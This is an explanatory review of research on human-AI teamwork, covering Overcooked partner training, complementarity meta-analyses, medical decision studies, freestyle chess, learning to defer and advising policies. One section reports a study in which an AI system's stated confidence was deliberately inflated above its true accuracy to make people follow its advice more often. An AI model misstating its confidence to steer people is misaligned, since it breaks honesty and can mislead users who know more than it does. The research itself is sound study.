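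To train an agent for human partners, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing together, with about 16 games for each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a behavioural clone on each half. A new agent then trained with one clone as its partner, using reinforcement learning (trial and error to increase its score). The other clone stood in for people in tests. The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random when this happened.

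Even so, the agent that had trained with a clone scored much higher with the stand-in than agents that had trained only with each other. A clone used as the partner generally scored somewhere in between. Learning how best to respond to an imitation of people was therefore more useful than just imitating them.

The researchers then had 60 people play in all five kitchens, with each person paired with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than its rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two, where the clones were also poor imitations of people. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulations. The researchers suspect this is because people adapted to the awkward self-play agents, which the stand-in could not do.

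They also tested a program that planned its moves using a model of its partner. It did well when the model was exact, but when it had a model of one clone and was paired with the other, it got stuck in loops. As with the weakened Stockfish in chess, having a wrong model of the partner could be worse than having no model.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation for their results. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with a clone encounters more varied situations. This variety might help the agent, rather than the clone's resemblance to a person. They thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

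### Partners at several stages of skill

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used no recordings of people. In the first stage of their method, fictitious co-play, they trained 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random start, so that the agents developed different habits. They saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. In the second stage, a new agent trained with all 96 versions. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them, including the incompetent ones.

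Training with the less skilled partners was essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with various test partners, depending on whether the agent had trained with all three versions or only with the finished ones.

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents, at mixed stages | 11.2 | 6.9 |
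| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of partners mattered less than their range of skill. When paired with the human clone, an agent that had trained with only four self-play agents, each at three stages of training, delivered 8.4 soups, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had trained with 32 finished partners. Increasing the number from 32 to 128 made almost no difference.

The researchers then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners and earned ten cents for every soup. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups overall than teams with self-play agents or with an agent trained on a human clone. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every other agent, though their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only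 just statistically significant.

One reason may be that people spend much of a game standing still. Fully trained agents rarely do this, so an agent that has trained only with them has no experience of a partner standing in its way. It gets plenty of that experience by training with an untrained partner.

These results show that an agent does not need human data to work well with people in this game, but the comparison was too uneven to show that human data is useless. The clone-trained agent practised with a single clone, based on half of only five human games per kitchen, while the fictitious co-play agent practised with 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the variety of their method with the more humanlike play of a clone.

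### Varied skill or varied situations?

Weak partners also create unusual situations, such as plates left all over the kitchen. An agent might benefit from experiencing these situations without learning anything about skill. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar situations in *OvercookedV2*.

Researchers trained ten agents separately in self-play and then paired them with each other. In one kitchen, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies but only 59 with each other. The researchers then trained ten more agents, which also practised only with their own copies but started from situations that had come up in games between different agents. The average score with an unfamiliar partner rose to 140. In another kitchen, the same change raised it from 138 to 193, almost what these agents scored with their own copies.

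Much of what looked like an inability to cooperate was therefore a lack of experience with certain situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is a poor test of coordination. They designed harder kitchens in which, for example, only one cook can see which soup to make. In tests without human players, fictitious co-play averaged only between 1 and 46 points with unfamiliar partners in these kitchens, while ordinary self-play agents scored more than 140 with copies of themselves.

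Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Carroll's team had proposed a similar experiment six years earlier. Jha's team trained an agent only with itself, in a constantly changing series of randomly generated kitchens. They then tested it with 80 people in two kitchens it had not trained in, where it scored significantly higher than a fictitious co-play agent that had trained in both.

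Jha's agent scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and trains its agent to predict what the partner will do. But people rated Jha's agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. The researchers suggest that giving way to people can lower the score when their plan is poor.

### Agents that adjust to a partner's skill

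Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of variety in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. (This is not the Zhang who led the work on Allie.) Their agent trained in randomly generated kitchens with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of their training. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires anticipating what the partner will do.

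In November 2026 the team reported a test in which 73 people each played one game with each of six agents. Again, the new agent had not trained in the test kitchens. It scored significantly higher than all the others, including a fictitious co-play agent and one that used Jha's method. People also rated it as the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

The agent receives no information about its partner's skill, but its internal activity contains an estimate of it. A simple classifier using this activity predicted better than chance whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. In the games with people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much *Overcooked* experience the players reported.

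The agent's behaviour also changed with its partner's skill. In one situation, the agent is holding an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion and another pot contains two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, where the partner can add the third onion. With an unskilled one, it tends to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself. The agent gives up the more efficient plan when its partner might not complete it, much as the brain does when it chooses the bishop in the chess example.

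It is less certain that estimating skill raised the scores. Removing the prediction task lowered scores in tests with other AI agents, but that task teaches the agent about kitchens as well as partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the task helps.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also supports training with imperfect partners. In its experiment, agents that had trained with a variety of suboptimal partners worked well with 40 people in one-minute games.

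Most of these tests give strangers only a short time together, so they provide little evidence about longer partnerships. Researchers have started to try other arrangements. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each agent, which gave the agents time to adapt. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), some of the 30 participants worked in teams of two people and one AI agent.

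### What human data adds

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared human data and simulated partners more fairly. The researchers used a generative model, a network that produces new examples similar to those it learned from. The model reduces each recorded game to a short list of numbers representing the player's style and skill, and can turn any such list back into a way of playing. By choosing new lists, the researchers could create many new partners, including ones that fall between the recorded players.

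The method can use recordings of people or of simulated agents, so a small set of human games can now provide more than a single cloned training partner. In tests with real players, agents trained on human data did better than those trained with simulated partners, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen. The generative model improved results with both kinds of data. These results contradict the ranking Strouse and colleagues found and suggest that their clone-trained agent did worse because its training lacked variety, not because its data came from people.

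Human data may matter for more than the score. In Strouse's own experiment, the clone-trained agent delivered about as many soups with people as an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, but people clearly preferred the clone-trained agent.

In this game, much of an agent's success with people comes from training with partners of varied skill, though training in varied kitchens can partly replace this. Human data is not necessary, but it seems to help further when it produces varied partners. How much it helps the newest systems is unknown. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, for example, did not compare their agent with one trained on human data.

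Self-trained partners also all pursue the same goal, a limitation that adding more skill levels cannot remove. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with orders for both onion and tomato soup and a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent added onions to the person's tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. It had trained with partners that ranged from very poor to expert at earning points, but with none that preferred tomatoes to onions.

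## When do a person and a machine together decide better than either alone?

In *Overcooked* and the team versions of chess, both partners have to act, so researchers compare one team with another. But many real decisions could be left to either partner alone, as when a doctor and a diagnostic program can each judge the same X-ray. In terms of accuracy, combining them is worthwhile only if the team beats the better of the two, which is called complementarity.

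In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "synergy" for a team that decides better than either the person or the machine alone, and "augmentation" for a team that decides better than the unaided person. Augmentation is a weak test when the machine is more accurate than the person, because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, the person can pass it by always following the machine. Augmentation still matters where the law or ethics requires a person to decide.

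### One hundred decisions

Suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 100 cases.

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the machine | 20 |
| Only the person | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The machine alone scores 80 and the person alone scores 70. A team that always chose the right partner would score 90. The person can raise the team's score above the machine's by correcting it in the ten cases where only the person is right, but can lower it by overturning the machine's answer in the 20 cases where only the machine is right. The selection problem is to work out which partner to believe without knowing the right answer.

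Now the person sees the machine's answers and makes the final decisions. If the person corrects five of the machine's errors but overturns eight of its right answers, the team scores 80 + 5 − 8 = 77. This is better than the person would have done alone, but worse than the machine's own score of 80.

This person has some idea of when to trust the machine. They insist on their own answer in 50% of the cases where only they are right and in 40% of the cases where only the machine is right. But the machine is right in twice as many of these disagreements as the person is, so the pair would do better than the machine alone only if the person were more than twice as likely to insist when right as when wrong.

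Whether the team counts as better also depends on the benchmark. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) compares the team with the better partner in each case, which in this example means a score of 90. A team that only chooses between its partners' answers can never beat that benchmark, but one that averages two numerical estimates can, because the truth may lie between them. If the person guesses 90, the machine guesses 120 and the truth is 100, the average of 105 is closer than either guess.

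Complementarity is a limited measure of success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that two very inaccurate partners achieve it if they are slightly more accurate together than either is alone. Complementarity also doesn't measure the size of the gain or the time and effort it takes.

### What 106 experiments found

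Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers for experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 74 suitable papers with 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation. A positive g means the team did better.

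| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on which was stronger, as two tasks with the same experimental design show. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

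Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Simple arithmetic may also explain part of the pattern. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and they may tend to keep their own answers. Suppose the person in the example keeps 90% of their right answers when the machine disagrees, and 75% of their wrong answers when the machine is right. The team then scores 74, against 80 for the machine. If the person and the machine swap abilities, the same habits give a team score of 80.5, slightly above the person's 80, even though the person is no better at judging when to trust the machine.

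The results also depended on the type of task. When teams had to choose from a fixed set of options, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a piece of writing, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor stating its confidence made a significant difference on average.

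The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that most of them used fairly simple classifiers and predate today's leading language models. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average poorly predicts how any particular team will do. Newer AI could help teams by giving better advice, but it will also be the stronger partner more often, and teams did badly when the AI was stronger.

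### Did people have a chance to learn?

To solve the selection problem, people need to know when the machine tends to be wrong, and most of the experiments gave them little chance to find out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions that showed people the right answer after each case.

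Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than their better member (g = −0.31). With both, the average effect was g = 0.30. This is probably because an explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

This weakens the pessimistic reading of the meta-analysis but does not overturn it. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied feedback within the same experiment, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also found, in three studies with data on individual decisions, that people learned to agree with a better AI when they had useful signals. Learning to agree brings the team's score closer to the AI's, but people must also learn when to disagree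 if the team is to exceed it.

### How shared mistakes limit the gain

How much a person and a machine can gain by working together depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions, as well as on how accurate each is. For example, a person might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and a machine 80. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 6 questions (30% × 20%), so a team that always chose the right answer when either had it would score about 94. If the person is wrong every time the machine is, that team would score 80, the same as the machine alone.

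In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured this overlap with pictures of objects such as cars, cats and ovens, distorted to make them hard to recognise. They collected about 29,000 judgements from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five types of neural network classified the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the judgements of two people, two networks, or one of each.

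The model estimates the correlation between two partners' underlying confidence in each possible label. It was about 0.7 for two people or two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. For two equally able partners, the theory gives

pair's ability = individual ability × √(2 / (1 + correlation))

Ability here means how clearly the right label stands out from the random variation in a partner's judgements. Pairing multiplies ability by 1.08 when the correlation is 0.7 and by 1.20 when it is 0.4. Pairing brings no gain when the correlation is 1, because the second partner only repeats the first.

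Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test than usual by requiring a pair made up of one person and one network to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. The mixed pair did so only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. Under the general version of their formula, with the correlations above, two networks do better than the mixed pair once a network is about 27% more able than a person. Lower correlation between person and machine would widen the range in which the mixed pair wins, but even with no correlation, a large enough difference in ability would make two networks the better pair.

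Confidence ratings helped the model choose which partner to rely on. On the most distorted pictures, combining only the partners' answers gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both partners' confidence and a correction for their typical errors raised accuracy to 74.8%.

The results look better than those of the meta-analysis partly because a statistical model made the final choice. In this theory, an ideal combination never does worse than its better member, because it can give little weight to the weaker one. A person who has to combine the machine's advice with their own opinion may give too much weight to either one.

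Steyvers and colleagues conclude that advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, and note that this conflicts with the aim of imitating people. A Maia network that made the same mistakes as a 1500-rated player would be a poor adviser to that player. It could still help predict those mistakes, so that a different system can step in when one is likely.

Human and machine predictions may also become less independent. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* argues that as algorithms improve and use more of the information that people use, their predictions will become more accurate and more similar to human ones, so the best weight on the human prediction will fall. The exception is unusual cases, such as a pandemic or a housing crash, in which past data may be a poor guide.

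In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a threshold for the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's. Above it, they say, no rule for combining the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner. When both partners have the same accuracy, near 50%, the threshold roughly equals that accuracy. They assume that each partner's evidence follows a symmetric bell curve, and their result does not cover discussions in which the partners reach a new answer.

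Such a sharp limit is doubtful. Guo and colleagues state that their formula is exact only near 50% accuracy, but they also apply the result to partners who are 80% accurate. At 80%, the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. In the theory of Steyvers and colleagues, which also assumes bell curves, two equally able partners always gain something unless their correlation is 1. It is safer to conclude that the possible gain shrinks as the overlap grows.

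### When overruling the machine pays

A low correlation makes it possible for the team to decide better than either partner alone, but does not guarantee it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a condition for yes-or-no questions, assuming that the team keeps any answer on which both partners agree. If the machine is the stronger partner, the team beats it exactly when the person overrules it rightly more often than wrongly. The person in the example overrules the machine rightly five times and wrongly eight times, so the team does not beat the machine. If the person is stronger, the team beats the person exactly when the machine changes the person's mind rightly more often than wrongly.

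The researchers checked this against seven medical studies. Doctors first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI.

| Task | Doctors | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% |
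| Colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The teams beat both partners only in the three studies where the doctors were slightly better than the AI, which fits the pattern in the meta-analysis. The largest gain was in the spinal X-ray study, which had only seven doctors and 12 images. The assumption about agreement also failed there, because the doctors sometimes changed an answer after the AI had agreed with it.

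Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Judging by their own counts, the problem may instead be that the doctors too rarely accepted the AI's corrections. Across the four studies, the doctors kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. When the AI contradicted a right answer, they kept it about 85% of the time or more, so they corrected most of the AI errors they could have corrected. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they still kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time. With the knee scans, they overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Giving their own answer first may have made them reluctant to change it.

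### An experiment in which teams won

A person and a stronger machine together can beat the machine alone if the person notices the right errors. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom ran a simulated shop, deciding in each period how much of a product to order. They earned money from sales and paid to store what was left over. Deliveries could take time, and some never arrived.

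A standard formula recommended an order based on past demand. A language model could adjust this recommendation, using information such as the date and the type of product. The researchers compared three ways of involving people:

- People saw only the formula's recommendation and decided for themselves. They scored 0.466 on a scale of normalised profit.
- People saw the language model's recommendation and its reasoning, then decided. They scored 0.534.
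- The language model decided, and people could give it general guidance every four periods. This scored 0.464.

The score of 0.534 is about 10% higher than 0.484, the better of the scores for the language model without people and people without the language model. The people working without the language model already had the formula's advice, so the experiment tests what people and a language model add to each other, not how people do without any help.

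People working with a machine can have a higher average score than either the people or the machine alone, even if no individual beats the better of their own score and the machine's. Suppose the machine scores 50, half of the people score 40 alone and the other half score 60. If the weaker people copy the machine and the stronger ones ignore it, the average rises from 50 to 55, but the weaker people only match the machine and the stronger ones score the same as they did alone.

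To rule this out, Baek and colleagues compared the distributions of scores. If 70% of people would score 50 or less with the better of the two alternatives, but only 40% of teams score that low, at least 30% of people must have gained. By this method, at least 60% of people gained in the first game, 30% in the second and 36% in the third. The average individual gain was clearly positive only in the first game, and the estimate for the second was slightly negative.

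People added most where the language model had misread the situation. In one game, the formula counted lost deliveries as still on their way and therefore recommended ordering too little. The language model sometimes missed this, and people ordered more. People also adjusted orders for a blazer, which sold less in summer and more towards autumn. The language model could reason about such things too, but it missed some that people caught. A better model might miss fewer, so the gain from involving people may not last. People also saw the results of their orders as they played, which gave them some of the feedback that most earlier studies lacked.

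### Freestyle chess

Chess has a longer record of how human-machine teams fare as machines improve. In 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament in which players could use any help, including computers and other people. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two New Hampshire amateurs with American ratings of 1685 and 1398, won it using four engines on three ordinary computers. Both teams in the final had computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), Cramton and Stephen beat a grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2.5 points to 1.5.

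Part of a freestyle player's job was to choose between engines that recommended different moves. Knowing how each engine tends to go wrong may help more with this choice than being a strong player. But two amateurs winning one tournament is weak evidence that playing strength did not matter. The organisers said in ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* (2008) that a weak player with a powerful machine and a good collection of openings could win a prize "with a bit of luck", but that an experienced team with powerful hardware had the best chances.

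Engines without human partners also competed in the early events. One of them, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, finished first among 112 participants in the June 2007 qualifying tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came sixth in the ten-player final. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, and Iweta Rajlich won the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

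From the next event on, the organisers banned fully automatic play. In 2008 they judged people with machines to be "considerably stronger than pure engines". The results support this only loosely, because the teams differed in their hardware, engines and preparation, and nobody ran the same equipment with and without a person. Comparing the quality of moves is also difficult. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study, first used Rybka to judge the moves, then repeated the analysis with Stockfish because many teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased the results.

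Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use engines, shows how the human contribution has changed. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes an older game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). The engines' top-rated move would have won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found another move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate.

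Such wins have become rare. Edwards took the world title with only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. In another game from that final, Edwards planned to lure a pawn forward, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules of chess allow a draw in that case. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of its games, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records that all of them were draws.

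These draws show little sign of a human advantage, though they don't prove that people contribute nothing. If modern engines can already draw against anyone, a person who slightly improves an engine's moves may still never win a game. Choosing between engines no longer requires a person either. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system in which a program does this.

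## Does knowing a person's strengths help a machine share decisions or give advice?

Freestyle chess players had to judge which partner to trust in which position. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) isolated this skill in *Modeling the Centaur* by simulating a team of two programs, Maia 1900, which stood in for a person, and a version of Leela. Neither used search. The team played any move that both picked, and when they disagreed, another program, called the manager, chose between their two moves.

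In the main experiment, the two members were about equally strong. The table shows how they did in 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish.

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a chess expert as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on results | 0.54 |
| Team with near-perfect selection | 0.80 |

The chess expert was a newer version of Stockfish that evaluated both moves and chose the one it rated higher. Increasing its search depth from 1 to 15 raised the team's score only from 0.48 to 0.50, although at depth 15 the expert would have scored 0.94 playing alone. The extra depth helped little because the expert evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it might choose a sharp attack that Maia and Leela would then mishandle. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the "curse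 of knowledge". A brain in the hand-and-brain game makes the same mistake if it assumes that its hand will play perfectly.

The researchers trained a network as the manager, to choose between Maia and Leela from the position without seeing their moves. For each disagreement, they let the team play on from both moves and trained the network on the results. They then repeated the process with the improved manager. The network learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack than to other pieces. But it gave no special weight to the squares involved in the suggested moves, so it probably chose by which kinds of position suited each player. The researchers found no simple rule that could replace the network.

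These gains vanished when one partner was much stronger. The researchers kept Maia but used stronger versions of Leela and matched them with stronger opponents. With the smallest difference in strength, both managers still beat Leela alone, and the expert did better than the trained manager. With larger differences, neither manager helped. Near-perfect selection still improved the results by using the weaker Maia's moves in a few important positions, but the managers could not identify those positions.

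The score of 0.80 probably overstates what a real manager could achieve, because the near-perfect selector could simulate the opponent's exact replies. The trained managers were specific to one pair of players and one opponent, and no people took part. The researchers did not test a team of two engines, so the gain may come from combining any two different players rather than from Maia's resemblance to a person.

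### Learning to defer

The chess team consulted both members on every move, which would be expensive if one of them were a doctor. In learning to defer, researchers train a system together with a rule for handing some cases to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the goal as making the following average error as small as possible:

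L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Here x is a case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the system's answer and m is the person's. The rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers to the person and 0 if it decides the case itself. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The formula therefore counts the system's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over.

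The best rule is for the system to defer to the person whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. If the system is 80% sure of its diagnosis and a radiologist is correct on 90% of similar scans, the radiologist should decide.

Networks cannot easily learn from this formula directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For each case, training raises the score of the right answer, and it also raises the score of "defer" if the person got that case right.

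A simpler method is to train the most accurate system possible, estimate the person's accuracy separately, and let whichever is more likely to be right make each decision. Joint training can do better when the system has too little data or capacity to learn everything. Suppose a small network can learn to recognise either birds or vehicles well, but not both, and the person is excellent at birds. The network may become mediocre at both if trained alone, whereas joint training can let it learn to recognise vehicles well and leave birds to the person.

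Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with a simulated expert whose mistakes matched those of typical online workers. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the system classified 52% of the images itself and left the rest to the expert, and their combined accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the simpler method. The advantage was larger when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and a different simulated expert, joint training reached 70.1% and the simpler method 62.3%.

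*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) scores the team by the value of its final decision, u, minus a penalty, c, if the system asks the person. The study used recorded answers from volunteers who classified galaxies and pathologists who looked for breast cancer in tissue slides. In both tasks, people and machine together did better than either alone. Joint training helped most when the network was too limited to master the task and when some errors were penalised more heavily than others. Its advantage may therefore shrink as systems become more capable.

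Sometimes it is best to leave every decision to people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) used data from an experiment with people to learn how many patients an algorithm should leave for them to match. In one analysis, the people did so well that the best choice was to leave them all 20.

Sharing decisions can also make a system less fair, even if each part is reasonably good. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tasks, detecting hate speech and offensive language in tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. The simulated expert's gap was only 3 points. The gap grew to 45 points when the simpler method divided the tweets between them, and joint training did not significantly reduce it.

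### Is the most accurate system the best teammate?

A system that defers still makes some decisions itself, but when a person has to make every decision, an AI system can only advise. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that the most accurate AI may not be the best adviser, just as the top-ranked tennis player may not be the best doubles partner.

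In their model, the person either accepts the system's recommendation or works out the answer alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and working alone costs λ points in effort. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, accepting is worthwhile when the system's confidence is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. This person redoes every case where the system is less than 75% confident, so the system's accuracy on those cases makes no difference. The team gains if the system becomes reliably confident about more cases, even if it becomes less accurate on the ones the person redoes.

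The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is weak. Bansal and colleagues trained systems to maximise the team's expected reward, which they calculated from the system's confidence. On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the argument, this training lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's actual reward from 0.59 to 0.65. However, the actual reward fell on all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital.

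On two of these datasets, the system's accuracy dropped to about 50% and the team's reward was 0.5, the same as the modelled person would earn by working alone on every case. The system's confidence had apparently become too low for the person to accept any of its advice. The researchers note that raising the expected reward often did not raise the actual reward. The tests also used a formula in place of a real person.

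### Adjusting the system's stated confidence

Real people don't apply an exact threshold to a system's confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) measured how people respond to advice, then changed the system's stated confidence to improve their final decisions.

The researchers first collected answers from about 250 people on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities in photographs, detecting sarcasm in online comments and guessing people's incomes from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could then move the marker, which they did about half of the time. The researchers trained one small network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict how much.

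They then used these networks to choose two numbers, α and β, for restating the system's confidence:

stated log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes about 80%, but the recommended answer stays the same. The version that worked best in simulations made the advice sound more confident than it should have been.

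For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the adjusted confidence. The adjusted version improved accuracy on nearly every task. They then repeated two of the tasks with 50 people each in the United Kingdom. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with the adjusted version for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant.

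These gains do not require a detailed understanding of people. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while people without advice were right 64% to 73% of the time. When advice is more accurate than the people receiving it, almost anything that makes them follow it more often should help. The same adjustment could do harm if the users were experts who knew more than the system. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, so its mistakes may have been more like people's mistakes than a real system's would be.

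### Learning when to stay silent

A system can also influence decisions by choosing when to give advice. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 online participants. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. An existing algorithm also estimated this risk.

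The researchers trained an advising policy on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment. Its inputs were the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate, and it showed the person the algorithm's estimate only if doing so seemed likely to help. The table compares this policy with other ways of giving advice. The linear score is 1 minus the distance between the estimate and what happened, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the square of that distance.

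| When people saw the advice | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Only when it was better than their own estimate | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The learned policy showed the advice in 37% of cases and did better on both scores than always showing it. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80, so people with the learned policy did better than it on one measure and worse on the other. The result in the last row depends on knowing what each defendant went on to do, so no real policy could match it, but it shows how much the scores could improve with better timing.

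People also took advice more seriously when they saw it less often. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they adopted its estimate 74% of the time with the learned policy and 31% of the time when they always saw the advice. Better timing may explain part of this difference. But even among participants who saw advice at random, those who happened to see less of it followed it more often.

With constant advice, people classed 38% of harmless defendants as high-risk and 42% of defendants who broke their terms as low-risk. The learned policy reduced the first figure to 23% but raised the second to 51%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs the two errors.

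Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also take into account the time an expert spends on advice that contradicts their judgement. Their AI adviser learns an individual's strengths and how that person responds to advice, and gives no advice when the likely benefit is not worth the effort. This adviser did better than standard ones, but the tests combined real data with simulated behaviour.

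An experiment from October 2026 shows that people respond differently when an AI system withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. For about half of them, the system withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone then received advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often people followed this advice.

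| Participants | Constant advice before | Some advice withheld before |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
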